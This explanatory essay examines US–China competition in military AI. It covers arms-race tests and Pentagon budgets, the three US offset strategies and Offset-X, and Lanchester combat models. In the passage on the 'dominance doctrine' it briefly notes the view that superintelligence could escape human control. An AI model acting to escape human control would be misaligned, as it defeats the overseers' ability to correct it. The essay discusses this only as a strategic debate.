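# Military AI as a Technology Race: Decisive Advantage, Offsets and Breakout between the United States and China

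## How does a technology race differ from an arms race?

Politicians and journalists often describe the competition between the United States and China to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and use it in their armed forces as an arms race. Several analysts of military technology reject that phrase and call it a technology race. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons or military spending in reaction to each other. In a technology race, they compete to develop and use something that has both civilian and military value, and a state can grow stronger through it without fielding any new weapons.

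AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, like electricity or computing. This makes it harder than it would be for a new missile to judge whether the first state to pull ahead could gain an advantage that its rivals could not reverse, or whether the technology could make up for a rival's larger forces or better position. Treating the competition as an arms race focuses attention on weapons and military budgets and misses much of what the United States and China are competing over.

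### The tests for an arms race

Political scientists use the term "arms race" more strictly than headline writers do. In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace reserved it for "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. He also required that military rivalry, rather than domestic politics, drive that growth, and that the countries have roughly comparable strength and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25. Standard cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

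In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied these tests to AI. He accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on comparable strength and interdependent policies, but found that they fail the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. Doubling that amount in a year would have raised the whole budget by less than one per cent. Scharre conceded that other scholars set different thresholds and that some set none, but most look for a rapid rise above normal levels.

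In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent and added, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He attributed the figure to work Bloomberg did "a couple years ago" and named no budget year, so it may be the 2020 estimate rounded up or a later count. The figure is rough because, according to Scharre, the Pentagon has no good total of its own.

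The budget request of April 2026 would overtake it. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked for $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified item called "AI-enabled deterrence", and $500 million for projects that automate work such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. Another $53.6 billion would go to drones and defences against them, but only part of that is for AI. The trade publication MeriTalk gives a broader total of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that link the services' sensors and commanders.

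| What the count includes | Amount | Total budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 | $5 billion | over $700 billion | about 0.7% |
| AI items in the fiscal 2027 request | $48.9 billion | $1,450 billion | 3.4% |
| AI plus joint command and control, fiscal 2027 request | $58.5 billion | $1,450 billion | 4.0% |
| AI items plus drones and counter-drone defences, fiscal 2027 request | $102.5 billion | $1,450 billion | 7.1% |

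The shares for 2027 probably overstate the annual effort. MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as paying for several years of work, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the same of the drone money. Even so, the sums are large enough to matter to Wallace's test. The department put the overall increase at about 42 per cent, which implies a current budget of roughly $1,020 billion. On that base, $48.9 billion of new money in one year would add nearly five percentage points of growth. The drone money would bring the addition to ten points, enough to reach Wallace's threshold without any other increase. One small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would have gone from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year rise for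 any defence programme or office.

Congress has not approved the $102.5 billion, all of which is in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House adopted a framework with only $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has said that the full package is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senators have moved some of the package into the regular budget, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems,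 including an extra $3 billion for the working group that had asked for $54.6 billion.

Without the $350 billion, the request comes to $1,100 billion, an increase of about 8 per cent before inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the committee's plan the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation, yet puts it at 3.22 per cent of GDP, well under the Cold War average. An arms race also requires two countries, and China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025, which is below the threshold too. Scharre's conclusion therefore holds for now, but the 1 per cent figure is a poor reason for it. The American request came close enough to the threshold that a single vote in Congress could change that conclusion.

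### What changes when the prize is a general-purpose technology

In earlier arms races, James Lewis writes for the think tank CEPA, a count of battleships, missiles or bombs showed who was ahead, though not who could use them well. AI has no equivalent count. Analysts can choose among research spending, chip production, business adoption and the number of military systems that use AI, and Lewis warns that an artful selection of these can support any story. Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can see that its rival has three times as many aircraft and decide against a war, but it can find out whose software for coordinating drones is better only by fighting. Two governments could therefore each believe that they hold the advantage, which is one way wars start.

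In the AI race, private companies do most of the building. Lewis describes the competition as largely commercial, with dozens of firms responding to market forces and revenue as the most reliable measure of success. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* likewise treats the contest as one among groups "not restricted to states" that can assemble the resources for AI infrastructure and large models. The line between civilian and military work is faint and getting fainter. Chatham House (2026) finds that commercial AI firms are increasingly embedded in national security work and that investment in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, is accelerating around the world. By far the largest AI item in the Pentagon's request is $46 billion for computing centres, much of it for clusters of the same kind of processor that companies use to train and run commercial models. No count of weapons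 would include this spending, though whether it qualifies as "arms" depends on the definition.

A technology race can also strengthen a state in more ways than an arms race can. Scharre argues in a 2021 article that the larger long-term benefits may come from outside the military, because small yearly gains in productivity compound over decades into a large difference in national power. The historical model is industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany and rose by 7 per cent in Russia. In 1790 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter, but by 1900 Europe made 62 per cent and China 6 per cent. Better intelligence can also strengthen a state. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States could watch the preparations by satellite and share what it saw with doubtful European allies.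 AI that reads such material faster would strengthen a state in the same way without adding to its arsenal.

Even so, access to the technology is not enough. Scharre expects the United States and China to have roughly the same level of AI and calls the military contest an adoption competition, because a lead of six to twelve months between laboratories matters little when armed forces are five or ten years behind the laboratories.

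A race also needs a finish line, and in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, an essay republished by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the two countries were racing toward. They described machine learning as a vast toolbox, argued that AI was unsuited to being a strategic weapon, and found no clear sense in which a nation could "win" at it. They also thought the arms-race frame was harmful because it would make the United States slower to share data and software, or to help build AI for problems that all countries face. Their expectation that AI would only improve existing weapons and battlefield awareness step by step "for the foreseeable future" has aged badly, since it predates the systems that now write software and prove theorems. Their question about winning has held up better, though one school of thought answers that the winner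 is whoever first builds AI good enough to take over AI research.

### Why the label persists

The usual marks of an arms race are growth in spending and mutual reaction. The label is easier to defend on the second, because American officials justify their choices by reference to China. Lawfare quotes the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that "military AI is going to be a race" in which "speed wins", and Vice President Vance warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. A defender of the label can argue that if rivals speed up because they fear each other's progress, the small size of the budget line doesn't matter. Software is cheap compared with warships, so a race in it might never show up as abnormal military spending.

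Scharre accepts much of this but calls it a security dilemma, a term that the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978. In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Scharre worries mainly about reaction time. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Each side might automate more just to keep up, until commanders could no longer follow the fighting or stop it. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed", in the biological sense of predator and prey evolving against each other with no lasting gain to either.

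The same fear can lead armed forces to skip tests. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. No foreign rival caused the schedule pressure, but Hegseth's stated view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" suggests how a rival could add to such pressure.

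The reply describes motives well but is a weaker guide to where the competition takes place. Lawfare also reports that Senator Ted Cruz concluded from the race with China that Congress should regulate American AI companies lightly. He was reacting to a rival, but his position concerns civilian industry, so "technology race" describes it better.

### First-mover advantage, offset, breakout and decisive advantage

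A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. Even a very large advantage may be temporary. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. An offset is a strategy that uses technology and new ways of fighting to cancel a rival's existing advantage, such as larger numbers. A successful offset may only restore a balance. American planners have tried the strategy more than once since the 1950s.

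The word "breakout" comes from arms control, where it means a sudden move past agreed limits. In the Cold War, American officials worried that the Soviet Union would quietly prepare the parts of a nationwide missile defence, then abandon the 1972 treaty that restricted such systems and complete the system before the United States could respond. In negotiations over Iran, "breakout time" meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In both cases, the danger depends on how fast one side can move compared with how fast the other can respond.

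Some strategists now apply the word "breakout" to AI in a different sense, because there are no treaty limits on AI to exceed. A breakout in AI is a jump in one state's capability that is too fast for rivals to match or counter, and a state that achieves it is a breakout power. Other writers describe much the same event in different terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on the possibility that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors on a "strategic monopoly".

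The most demanding term is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A breakout need not produce a decisive strategic advantage, because a state could surprise its rivals, hold the lead for two years and then lose it.

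### Three strengths of claim

People who argue about whether AI will bring "dominance" are often defending claims of very different strength. The most modest claim is that AI gives its user a useful edge. Ukraine's war at sea shows how cheap new technology can provide such an edge, though most of the drones in that war are remotely controlled. According to Scharre, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions, and largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But this did not decide the war. On land, the front hardly moved, partly because drones overhead exposed any force that gathered to attack.

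A stronger claim is that AI could give one side victory in a regional war, such as one over Taiwan. That would require a large advantage in the particular place and kind of fighting that matters, but the advantage would have to last only until the fighting ended. The loser would keep its homeland, industry and nuclear weapons, and could spend the following years catching up.

Bostrom's term describes lasting global dominance, which requires much more. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that AI can deliver it the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI takes over the research that improves AI, so a small lead widens until no rival can close it. The leader turns that lead into new weapons and defences, including some that could disable an enemy's nuclear retaliation. It then uses them, or threatens to, to shut down every other advanced AI programme. The doctrine also assumes that the leader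 can control what it has built. Those who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to escape human control reject that assumption. A third group, whose view Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, expects AI to automate much human work without giving any single actor the means to prevail over all others.

Someone in that third group can still accept that AI confers a useful edge, and even that it might win a regional war. Much of the apparent disagreement among sceptics of the arms-race label disappears once these claims are separated. Scharre holds that early adopters of AI will probably gain significant national advantages, while Lewis denies that whoever dominates AI will be "the ruler of mankind", and both can be right. Evidence for a weaker claim lends little support to a stronger one, since a weapon that wins a battle may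 do nothing to stop the loser from copying it. Industrial Europe is perhaps the nearest precedent for dominance through a general-purpose technology. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. But this took generations, no single state held the advantage alone, and the European powers went to war with each other that summer.

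## What is a strategic offset, and how did the first three fare?

A state that pursues an offset tries to cancel a rival's strength without having to match it, which is a more limited aim than global dominance. The United States has attempted this three times since the 1950s. It targeted the Soviet Union with the first two offsets, and China and Russia with the third, which had AI as its main technology.

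### The logic of an offset

Planners begin with a specific advantage the rival holds, such as more tanks or a shorter distance to the likely battlefield. They then choose a field in which the rival is weak or slow to improve, and build forces for it, with units and tactics to use them. If they choose well, the rival must spend more to restore its advantage than the offset cost. Ukraine's drone boats offset Russia's Black Sea Fleet in roughly this way. In *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018), the defence scholar James Hasik adds that a good offset may impose such high costs that adversaries never become actual enemies.

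The cost comparison can also disfavour the United States. Hasik points out that American missile defences often fire interceptors that cost more than the missiles they stop, so an attacker can gain by firing more.

An offset involves new equipment, but its core is a new way of organising and directing forces across a whole campaign, according to Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence who led the third attempt. In a public discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he described British air defence in the Second World War, in which radar stations and spotters with binoculars reported to underground command centres, which directed fighters, guns and barrage balloons. Planners call such a combination of sensors, command posts and weapons a battle network.

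### Nuclear weapons against Soviet numbers

Nobody in the 1950s spoke of a "First Offset". Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study by the research organisation RAND, call the numbered labels ahistorical and note that Work and his colleagues used the story of earlier offsets to win support for their own programme. But President Eisenhower did face a real problem, because the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies in Western Europe. By Work's account, Eisenhower asked how many NATO divisions it would take to deter an attack without nuclear weapons, was told 92, and refused to pay for them.

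In 1953 Eisenhower's government chose to rely on America's lead in nuclear weapons, a strategy known as the New Look. Its founding document directed the United States to "consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions". Engineers shrank warheads until one, the Davy Crockett, was about the size of a football, and the army planned to give it to battalion commanders.

The army also needed a way to fight on a nuclear battlefield. In 1956 it began to reorganise each infantry division into five battle groups, spread out to survive atomic attack. Commanders struggled to control so many separate units with the radios of the time, and the army abandoned these "Pentomic" divisions in the early 1960s.

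Work considers the nuclear offset a success because it made Soviet generals change their plans. They decided to attack in successive waves at a single point, break through and send units deep into NATO's rear, where they expected NATO to refrain from using its nuclear weapons. But the change could also mean that the Soviet Union had found a way round the offset. No invasion came, but nobody can show that the nuclear threat was the reason.

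How long the offset lasted is also open to dispute. By the end of the 1950s, critics argued that a president would not start a nuclear war over a minor attack, and John F. Kennedy adopted a more flexible strategy in 1961. Some accounts date the offset's end to the 1970s, when the Soviet Union reached rough parity in long-range nuclear weapons. The reason was much the same on either date. American warheads worked as well as ever, but few people believed that the United States would use them first once the Soviet Union could reply in kind.

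### Precision weapons, stealth and networked sensors

Once the United States lost its nuclear superiority, its main problem was again the Soviet advantage in numbers. The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours had shown how quickly modern weapons could destroy an army; casualties in armoured units reached 50 per cent. According to Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a Pentagon research programme launched that year identified two options. The United States could make nuclear weapons more usable, for example with smaller warheads or neutron bombs, or it could develop conventional weapons that almost never missed. Its leaders chose conventional weapons because any use of nuclear ones might escalate.

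The Pentagon combined guided weapons, stealth aircraft, and sensors that could find Soviet forces far behind the front. William Perry, who ran its research, told Congress in 1978 that such weapons would move the competition to an area where the United States had "a fundamental long-term advantage". Digital microprocessors made much of this possible, and Work says that American planners knew the Soviet Union could not match them in that technology. Andrew Marshall, a leading Pentagon strategist, thought the expense would also strain the Soviet economy if Soviet leaders tried to keep up.

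The army also gave the weapons a clear purpose in its 1982 doctrine, AirLand Battle, which used coordinated air and ground strikes to hit the later waves of a Soviet attack before they could exploit a breakthrough. Soviet generals had adopted attacks in waves in response to American nuclear weapons. By 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, had concluded that precision conventional weapons could have battlefield effects close to those of nuclear ones.

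All of this was expensive. The American defence budget grew by more than 40 per cent after inflation between 1980 and 1986, although much of that money went to other things.

The offset had its first large trial against Iraq in 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army within six weeks. Only about 8 per cent of the weapons dropped in that war were guided, though the share rose in later campaigns. But Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, so we can infer little from its defeat about how the offset would have fared against the Soviet army it was meant to counter.

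American dominance lasted about 25 years by Work's count, from 1989 to 2014. The technology deserves only part of the credit, because the Soviet Union collapsed just as the United States was completing the offset. The lead then eroded as China and Russia built their own guided missiles and battle networks, as Marshall had predicted in 1993. Their missiles and air defences could threaten American forces both on the way to a war and after they arrived. The Pentagon called this "anti-access/area denial".

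### AI and autonomy, 2014 to 2018

In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that he expected to produce a third offset. This time the rivals' advantage was not mainly one of numbers. China and Russia had copied the precision weapons and networks of the previous offset, and the United States wanted to get ahead again. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, named AI and autonomy as the competition that the country most needed to dominate. In December 2015 Work set out five areas of technology:

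- Learning machines would sort intelligence data and respond to attacks too fast for people. Israel's Iron Dome already did some of this by ignoring rockets that would land on open ground.
- Human-machine collaboration would help people make decisions. The helmet of the F-35 fighter, for instance, gathers information from all around the aircraft into one display.
- Assisted human operations would give soldiers wearable electronics, and perhaps powered exoskeletons.
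- Human-machine combat teaming would pair crewed and uncrewed systems, as the army was already doing with Apache helicopters and Gray Eagle drones.
- Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons would keep working under cyberattack and jamming. The Pentagon was modifying one small bomb to find its target without GPS.

A learning network would connect all five. Work imagined a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships, with one flying high to watch how the ships defended themselves. If that missile saw an unfamiliar defence, it would report back, a learning machine would suggest a response, and a human commander would approve a software change for the next seven missiles.

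The Third Offset's budget was small for its ambition. In February 2016 a Pentagon official told Defense News (2016) that the department wanted $3.6 billion for it in fiscal year 2017, about 5 per cent of the department's research and development request, and $18 billion over five years.

| Area | Planned spending over five years |
|---|---|
| Countering anti-access/area denial | $3 billion |
| Submarine and undersea warfare | $3 billion |
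| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion |
| Guided munitions | $0.5 billion |
| Wargames and tests of new concepts | $0.5 billion |

These items add up to $11.7 billion. Inside Defense reported that more than $6 billion of the work was classified, which probably accounts for the rest. The Pentagon's comptroller said that the budget system had no tag for offset programmes, so the total depended partly on which programmes were counted. In Federal News Radio's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President*, the budget analyst Katherine Blakeley counted only the categories that the strategy was "really about" and found about $1 billion in a budget of more than $600 billion.

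### What the Third Offset achieved

Gentile and colleagues found that the programme did not produce capabilities that offset those of China and Russia, at least while it lasted, but it did create or strengthen several organisations. A new office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit, aimed to sign contracts with technology companies in about 60 days. One of its projects gave Navy SEALs a small drone that could map a room before anyone entered. Raj Shah, who ran the office, told the RAND researchers that such products mattered less than proving that the Pentagon could buy technology in a new way. The older Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, adapted an anti-aircraft missile to sink ships as well.

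The best-known AI project was Project Maven, which Work announced in April 2017. It used machine learning to search drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Google worked on it until employees protested against taking part in "the business of war" and the company became reluctant to continue. That was a setback for a strategy that depended on commercial AI firms.

Gentile and colleagues still judge the programme a success in a broader sense because it changed how the Pentagon thought. When Work returned to the department in 2014, many officials resisted calling China a competitor. The 2018 National Defense Strategy made competition between states its primary concern and listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies. The RAND researchers concede that they cannot show a direct link to the programme, and their verdict should be treated with some caution because they relied heavily on interviews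 with participants.

The label disappeared for several reasons. James Mattis, who became defence secretary in 2017, saw the Third Offset as a way to find new capabilities, not as a strategy. Work left that July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the programme's main panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018. Work came to think the name had provoked needless resistance. Gentile and colleagues argue that the effort ended largely because it had succeeded and its ideas had become official policy. Its view that China and Russia were serious military rivals did become policy, but its proposed remedy did so to a much lesser extent. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon strategy official, credits the Third Offset with preparing the ground for the 2018 strategy, but said the new strategy focused less on technology than the Third Offset had.

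### Was there a theory of victory?

Work was himself unsure how long an AI lead would last. In his 2015 speech he warned that commercial companies were driving the technology, so it would be "available to everybody", and that "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". USNI News quoted him in October 2016 as saying that the United States "may only have an advantage of five years". He hoped to stay ahead by moving faster, and said he didn't mind rivals following as long as the United States remained "a fast leader".

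Hasik shares the doubt about AI and raises a more basic objection. He argues that a good strategy needs an economical theory of victory, meaning an account of how the chosen forces would win at a bearable cost. The Third Offset listed technologies without explaining how they would cancel China's advantages in missiles and distance. Drone swarms might help, but unless large numbers were permanently stationed in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific, China and Russia would still start any war with larger forces nearby. Hasik also found little effort to develop the new units and doctrine that Work said were essential.

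Hasik also questions whether AI would offset China's strengths or America's. American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and large stocks of supplies, all of which make good targets. If AI makes precision weapons more effective and the technology spreads, China could gain more from it than the United States. He compares this with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up.

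The defenders base their answer on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an adversary that an attack would fail. Work argued that a force built for this purpose is also the best placed to win if deterrence breaks down. He insisted that technology is "never, never the final answer" and planned to use wargames and experiments to find the right ways to fight. At the same 2016 event, covered by USNI News, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the strategy "isn't an answer; it's a question". Even Hasik concedes that the precision offset also relied on immature technology and succeeded.

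This is a reasonable defence of experimenting, but it leaves much of Hasik's objection unanswered. The planners of the 1970s also wanted deterrence by denial, but they could say what their weapons were for: destroying the later waves of a Soviet attack. Work told the Brookings audience that "we don't know the destination" of the Third Offset, partly because the United States now faced two great powers with different strengths. Writing in War on the Rocks, Ben FitzGerald of the Center for a New American Security had concluded from an earlier speech by Work that Asia, Europe and the Middle East would each need a different offset.

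Hasik's alternative is to block China's sea trade from a distance, beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. This would make geography an advantage rather than an obstacle and would need no technological leap. But a blockade works slowly, and it would punish an invasion of Taiwan without physically stopping it. The best outcome Hasik describes is a stalemate followed by a return to something like the status quo.

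### When does an offset last?

| Offset | Rival's advantage | How long it lasted | What rivals needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from 1953 | Soviet numbers | Between 8 and about 20 years | A comparable nuclear arsenal |
| Precision weapons, stealth and sensors, from 1973 | Soviet numbers, after nuclear parity | About 25 years of dominance from 1989 | Advanced electronics, guided weapons and battle networks |
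| AI and autonomy, from 2014 | Chinese and Russian missiles and networks | No offset by 2018; Work feared that a lead might last only five years | Commercial AI and the ability to use it in war |

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since no Soviet invasion tested the first two, but they do suggest some conditions for success. The most obvious is that the technology must be hard for the rival to obtain. In the Cold War the American government paid for much of the relevant research and could restrict exports. Matt Turpin, a former Pentagon official, told the RAND researchers that it even stopped sales to the Soviet Union of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear, because of the electronics inside. By the mid-2010s, he said, China was supplying such components itself. AI is even harder to contain, because companies sell it around the world and software crosses borders easily.

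A technology that everyone can obtain may still give an advantage to whoever learns to use it first. Work compared the AI competition to the years between the world wars, when tanks, radios and aircraft were widely available and Germany combined them into blitzkrieg. Such an advantage depends on training and organisation, which rivals may find harder to copy than equipment. But armed forces can get the organisation wrong even when the weapons work, as the Pentomic divisions show.

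The rival must also believe that the state would use its new weapons. Nuclear weapons lost much of their value as an offset when using them became too dangerous, while precision weapons were useful because they carried less risk of escalation. Finally, an offset must address a clear military problem and keep its support after its founders leave. Work said that a successful one must pass "from administration to administration". The precision offset did so when Ronald Reagan expanded a modernisation programme begun under Jimmy Carter, but the Third Offset faded within a year or so of Work's departure.

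### Offset-X

Some of the same people tried again in 2023. *Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new strategy to the government, but it was not an official programme. It was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit organisation chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Work was among the project's leaders, and two of his former aides, Ylli Bajraktari and Greg Grant, also took part.

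It comes closer than the Third Offset to meeting Hasik's objection, because it begins with how China plans to win. According to Lynch and colleagues, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) practises "system destruction warfare". It would try to paralyse American forces by attacking the networks that connect their sensors, commanders and weapons. The proposed response has five aims: make war cheaper for the United States and its allies and costlier for China; weaken the methods and weapons the PLA has invested in; make American actions harder to predict; shift risk from people and expensive equipment to cheap machines; and restore the ability to send forces into heavily defended regions. American units would be smaller and more dispersed, and would train to keep fighting when their networks failed.

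Lynch and colleagues also accept that China may copy the technology, so they build on strengths they consider harder to copy. These include America's many alliances (China had only one formal ally, North Korea), its experience of coordinating different services in war, and its practice of letting junior leaders take the initiative. The advantages in coordination and initiative are less secure than the alliances. The PLA has made better coordination between its services a high priority, and Breaking Defense noted in its report on Work's 2015 speech that imperial and Nazi Germany both encouraged military initiative while suppressing dissent at home.

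Time is a harder problem, because new forces take years to develop. Lynch and colleagues wanted to deter an invasion of Taiwan between 2025 and 2030, but acknowledged that the United States would mostly have to fight with forces it had already designed. According to Pentagon guidance, the military designs a new force 5 to 15 years before using it. If an AI lead lasts only five years, as Work feared, a rival could catch up before the United States had fielded the force meant to exploit that lead. Software can change much faster, and Offset-X therefore treats how quickly armed forces update their software and AI models as one of the likely deciding factors in military strength.

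## How could AI change who wins battles?

Frequent software updates can decide a war only if better software changes how battles go. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They expect AI to raise the value of large numbers, deception and delegated command, and think it could eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers. They call the assessment preliminary, and much of it rests on simple models and historical cases.

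### Quantity against quality

The United States has relied on better weapons rather than more of them since the precision offset, and this has become expensive. In 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the price of a new fighter aircraft had risen roughly tenfold every 20 years since 1910. According to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, he joked that by 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one aircraft.

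AI could make large forces cheaper. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. Nobody has to fly it to stay in practice, so an air force could store it for years and test it occasionally, like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports RAND's estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter. Autonomy would also keep such aircraft useful under jamming, whereas the remotely controlled drones in Ukraine are useless once they lose their radio link, as Scharre noted in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

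Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI could let a side that chooses numbers over quality field the larger force and still spend less. In the past, such a side had to spend more in total to win.

### Lanchester's two laws

The standard way to estimate how much a numerical advantage matters in battle comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote equations for combat during the First World War. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Lanchester found that a force twice as large had once been twice as powerful, but machine guns and modern artillery made it four times as powerful.

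Lanchester's square law describes a battle in which every unit can find and shoot at any enemy, and switches to a new target after destroying the last one. Suppose Blue has B units, each of which destroys enemies at a rate b, and Red has R units with a rate r. Blue's numbers change at the rate dB/dt = −rR, and Red's at dR/dt = −bB. These equations imply that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. The winner is therefore the side that starts with the larger product of unit quality (b or r) and the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

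If 100 advanced drones fight 300 cheap ones, and each advanced drone is four times as effective as a cheap one, the advanced force has a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the cheap force has a strength of 300² = 90,000. The cheap force wins with about 224 drones left, the square root of the 50,000 difference in strength.

Lanchester also had a linear law, under which strength is quality times number. This reverses the result, because the advanced drones now have a strength of 400 against 300 and win with 25 left. The linear law applies when units fight a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where extra soldiers can only wait their turn. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels the benefit of its extra shooters.

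The RAND researchers use the square law, under which a force three times as large cancels a nine-to-one advantage in quality, because three squared is nine. In their example, 300 autonomous fighters with that advantage lose to 950 cheaper aircraft. In 1945, Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly the same advantage in lethality over the American P-51D Mustang, so three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel it.

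| Battle | Under the square law | Under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drones, each 4 times as effective, against 300 | The 300 win with about 224 left | The 100 win with 25 left |
| 300 fighters, each 9 times as effective, against 950 | The 950 win with about 304 left | The 300 win with about 194 left |

RAND estimates that 4.7 robotic fighters cost as much as one J-20, so 950 of them would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. With equal budgets, the side with the cheaper aircraft could overcome a quality advantage of up to 22 to one under the square law, but only 4.7 to one under the linear law. If extra equipment doubled the robotic fighter's cost, the same money would overcome an advantage of only 5.5 to one under the square law, and the better aircraft in RAND's example would win. RAND therefore warns the Pentagon against loading cheap aircraft with expensive features.

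Real air combat can be far more lopsided than the example. *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, by Vernon, reports that the F-15 has shot down 104 aircraft without a loss since 1976, and that ratios of 10 or 20 to one are more common than even matches. A fighter that detects its enemy first and fires from beyond the enemy's range meets almost no return fire, so extra opponents mostly give it more targets. Most of the F-15's victims belonged to weaker air forces, and the RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the best anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. But one aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on what future AI could do. The square law does reduce the effect of a higher limit, since ten times the numbers would cancel even a hundredfold advantage in quality.

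Neither law fits missiles well, because missiles arrive in bursts. Analysts often model them with Hughes's salvo equations, which subtract the shots the defender can stop from the shots the attacker fires. If a group of ships can stop 20 missiles at once, a salvo of 20 does nothing, but a salvo of 25 may score five hits. Adding cheap missiles therefore helps most when the salvo is just past the number the defender can stop.

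RAND's case for quantity is good where forces can find each other and concentrate their fire, but much weaker elsewhere. If RAND is right, a rival with slightly worse software but more factories could still beat the country that leads in AI.

### Hiding against finding

Many analysts expect AI to make forces much easier to find. Software can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any team of people. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the defence company Anduril, predicting that hiding will become "far more difficult, if not impossible". In *Hyperwar*, a book excerpt, Scharre also expects a more transparent battlefield, but thinks this will make camouflage and decoys more valuable.

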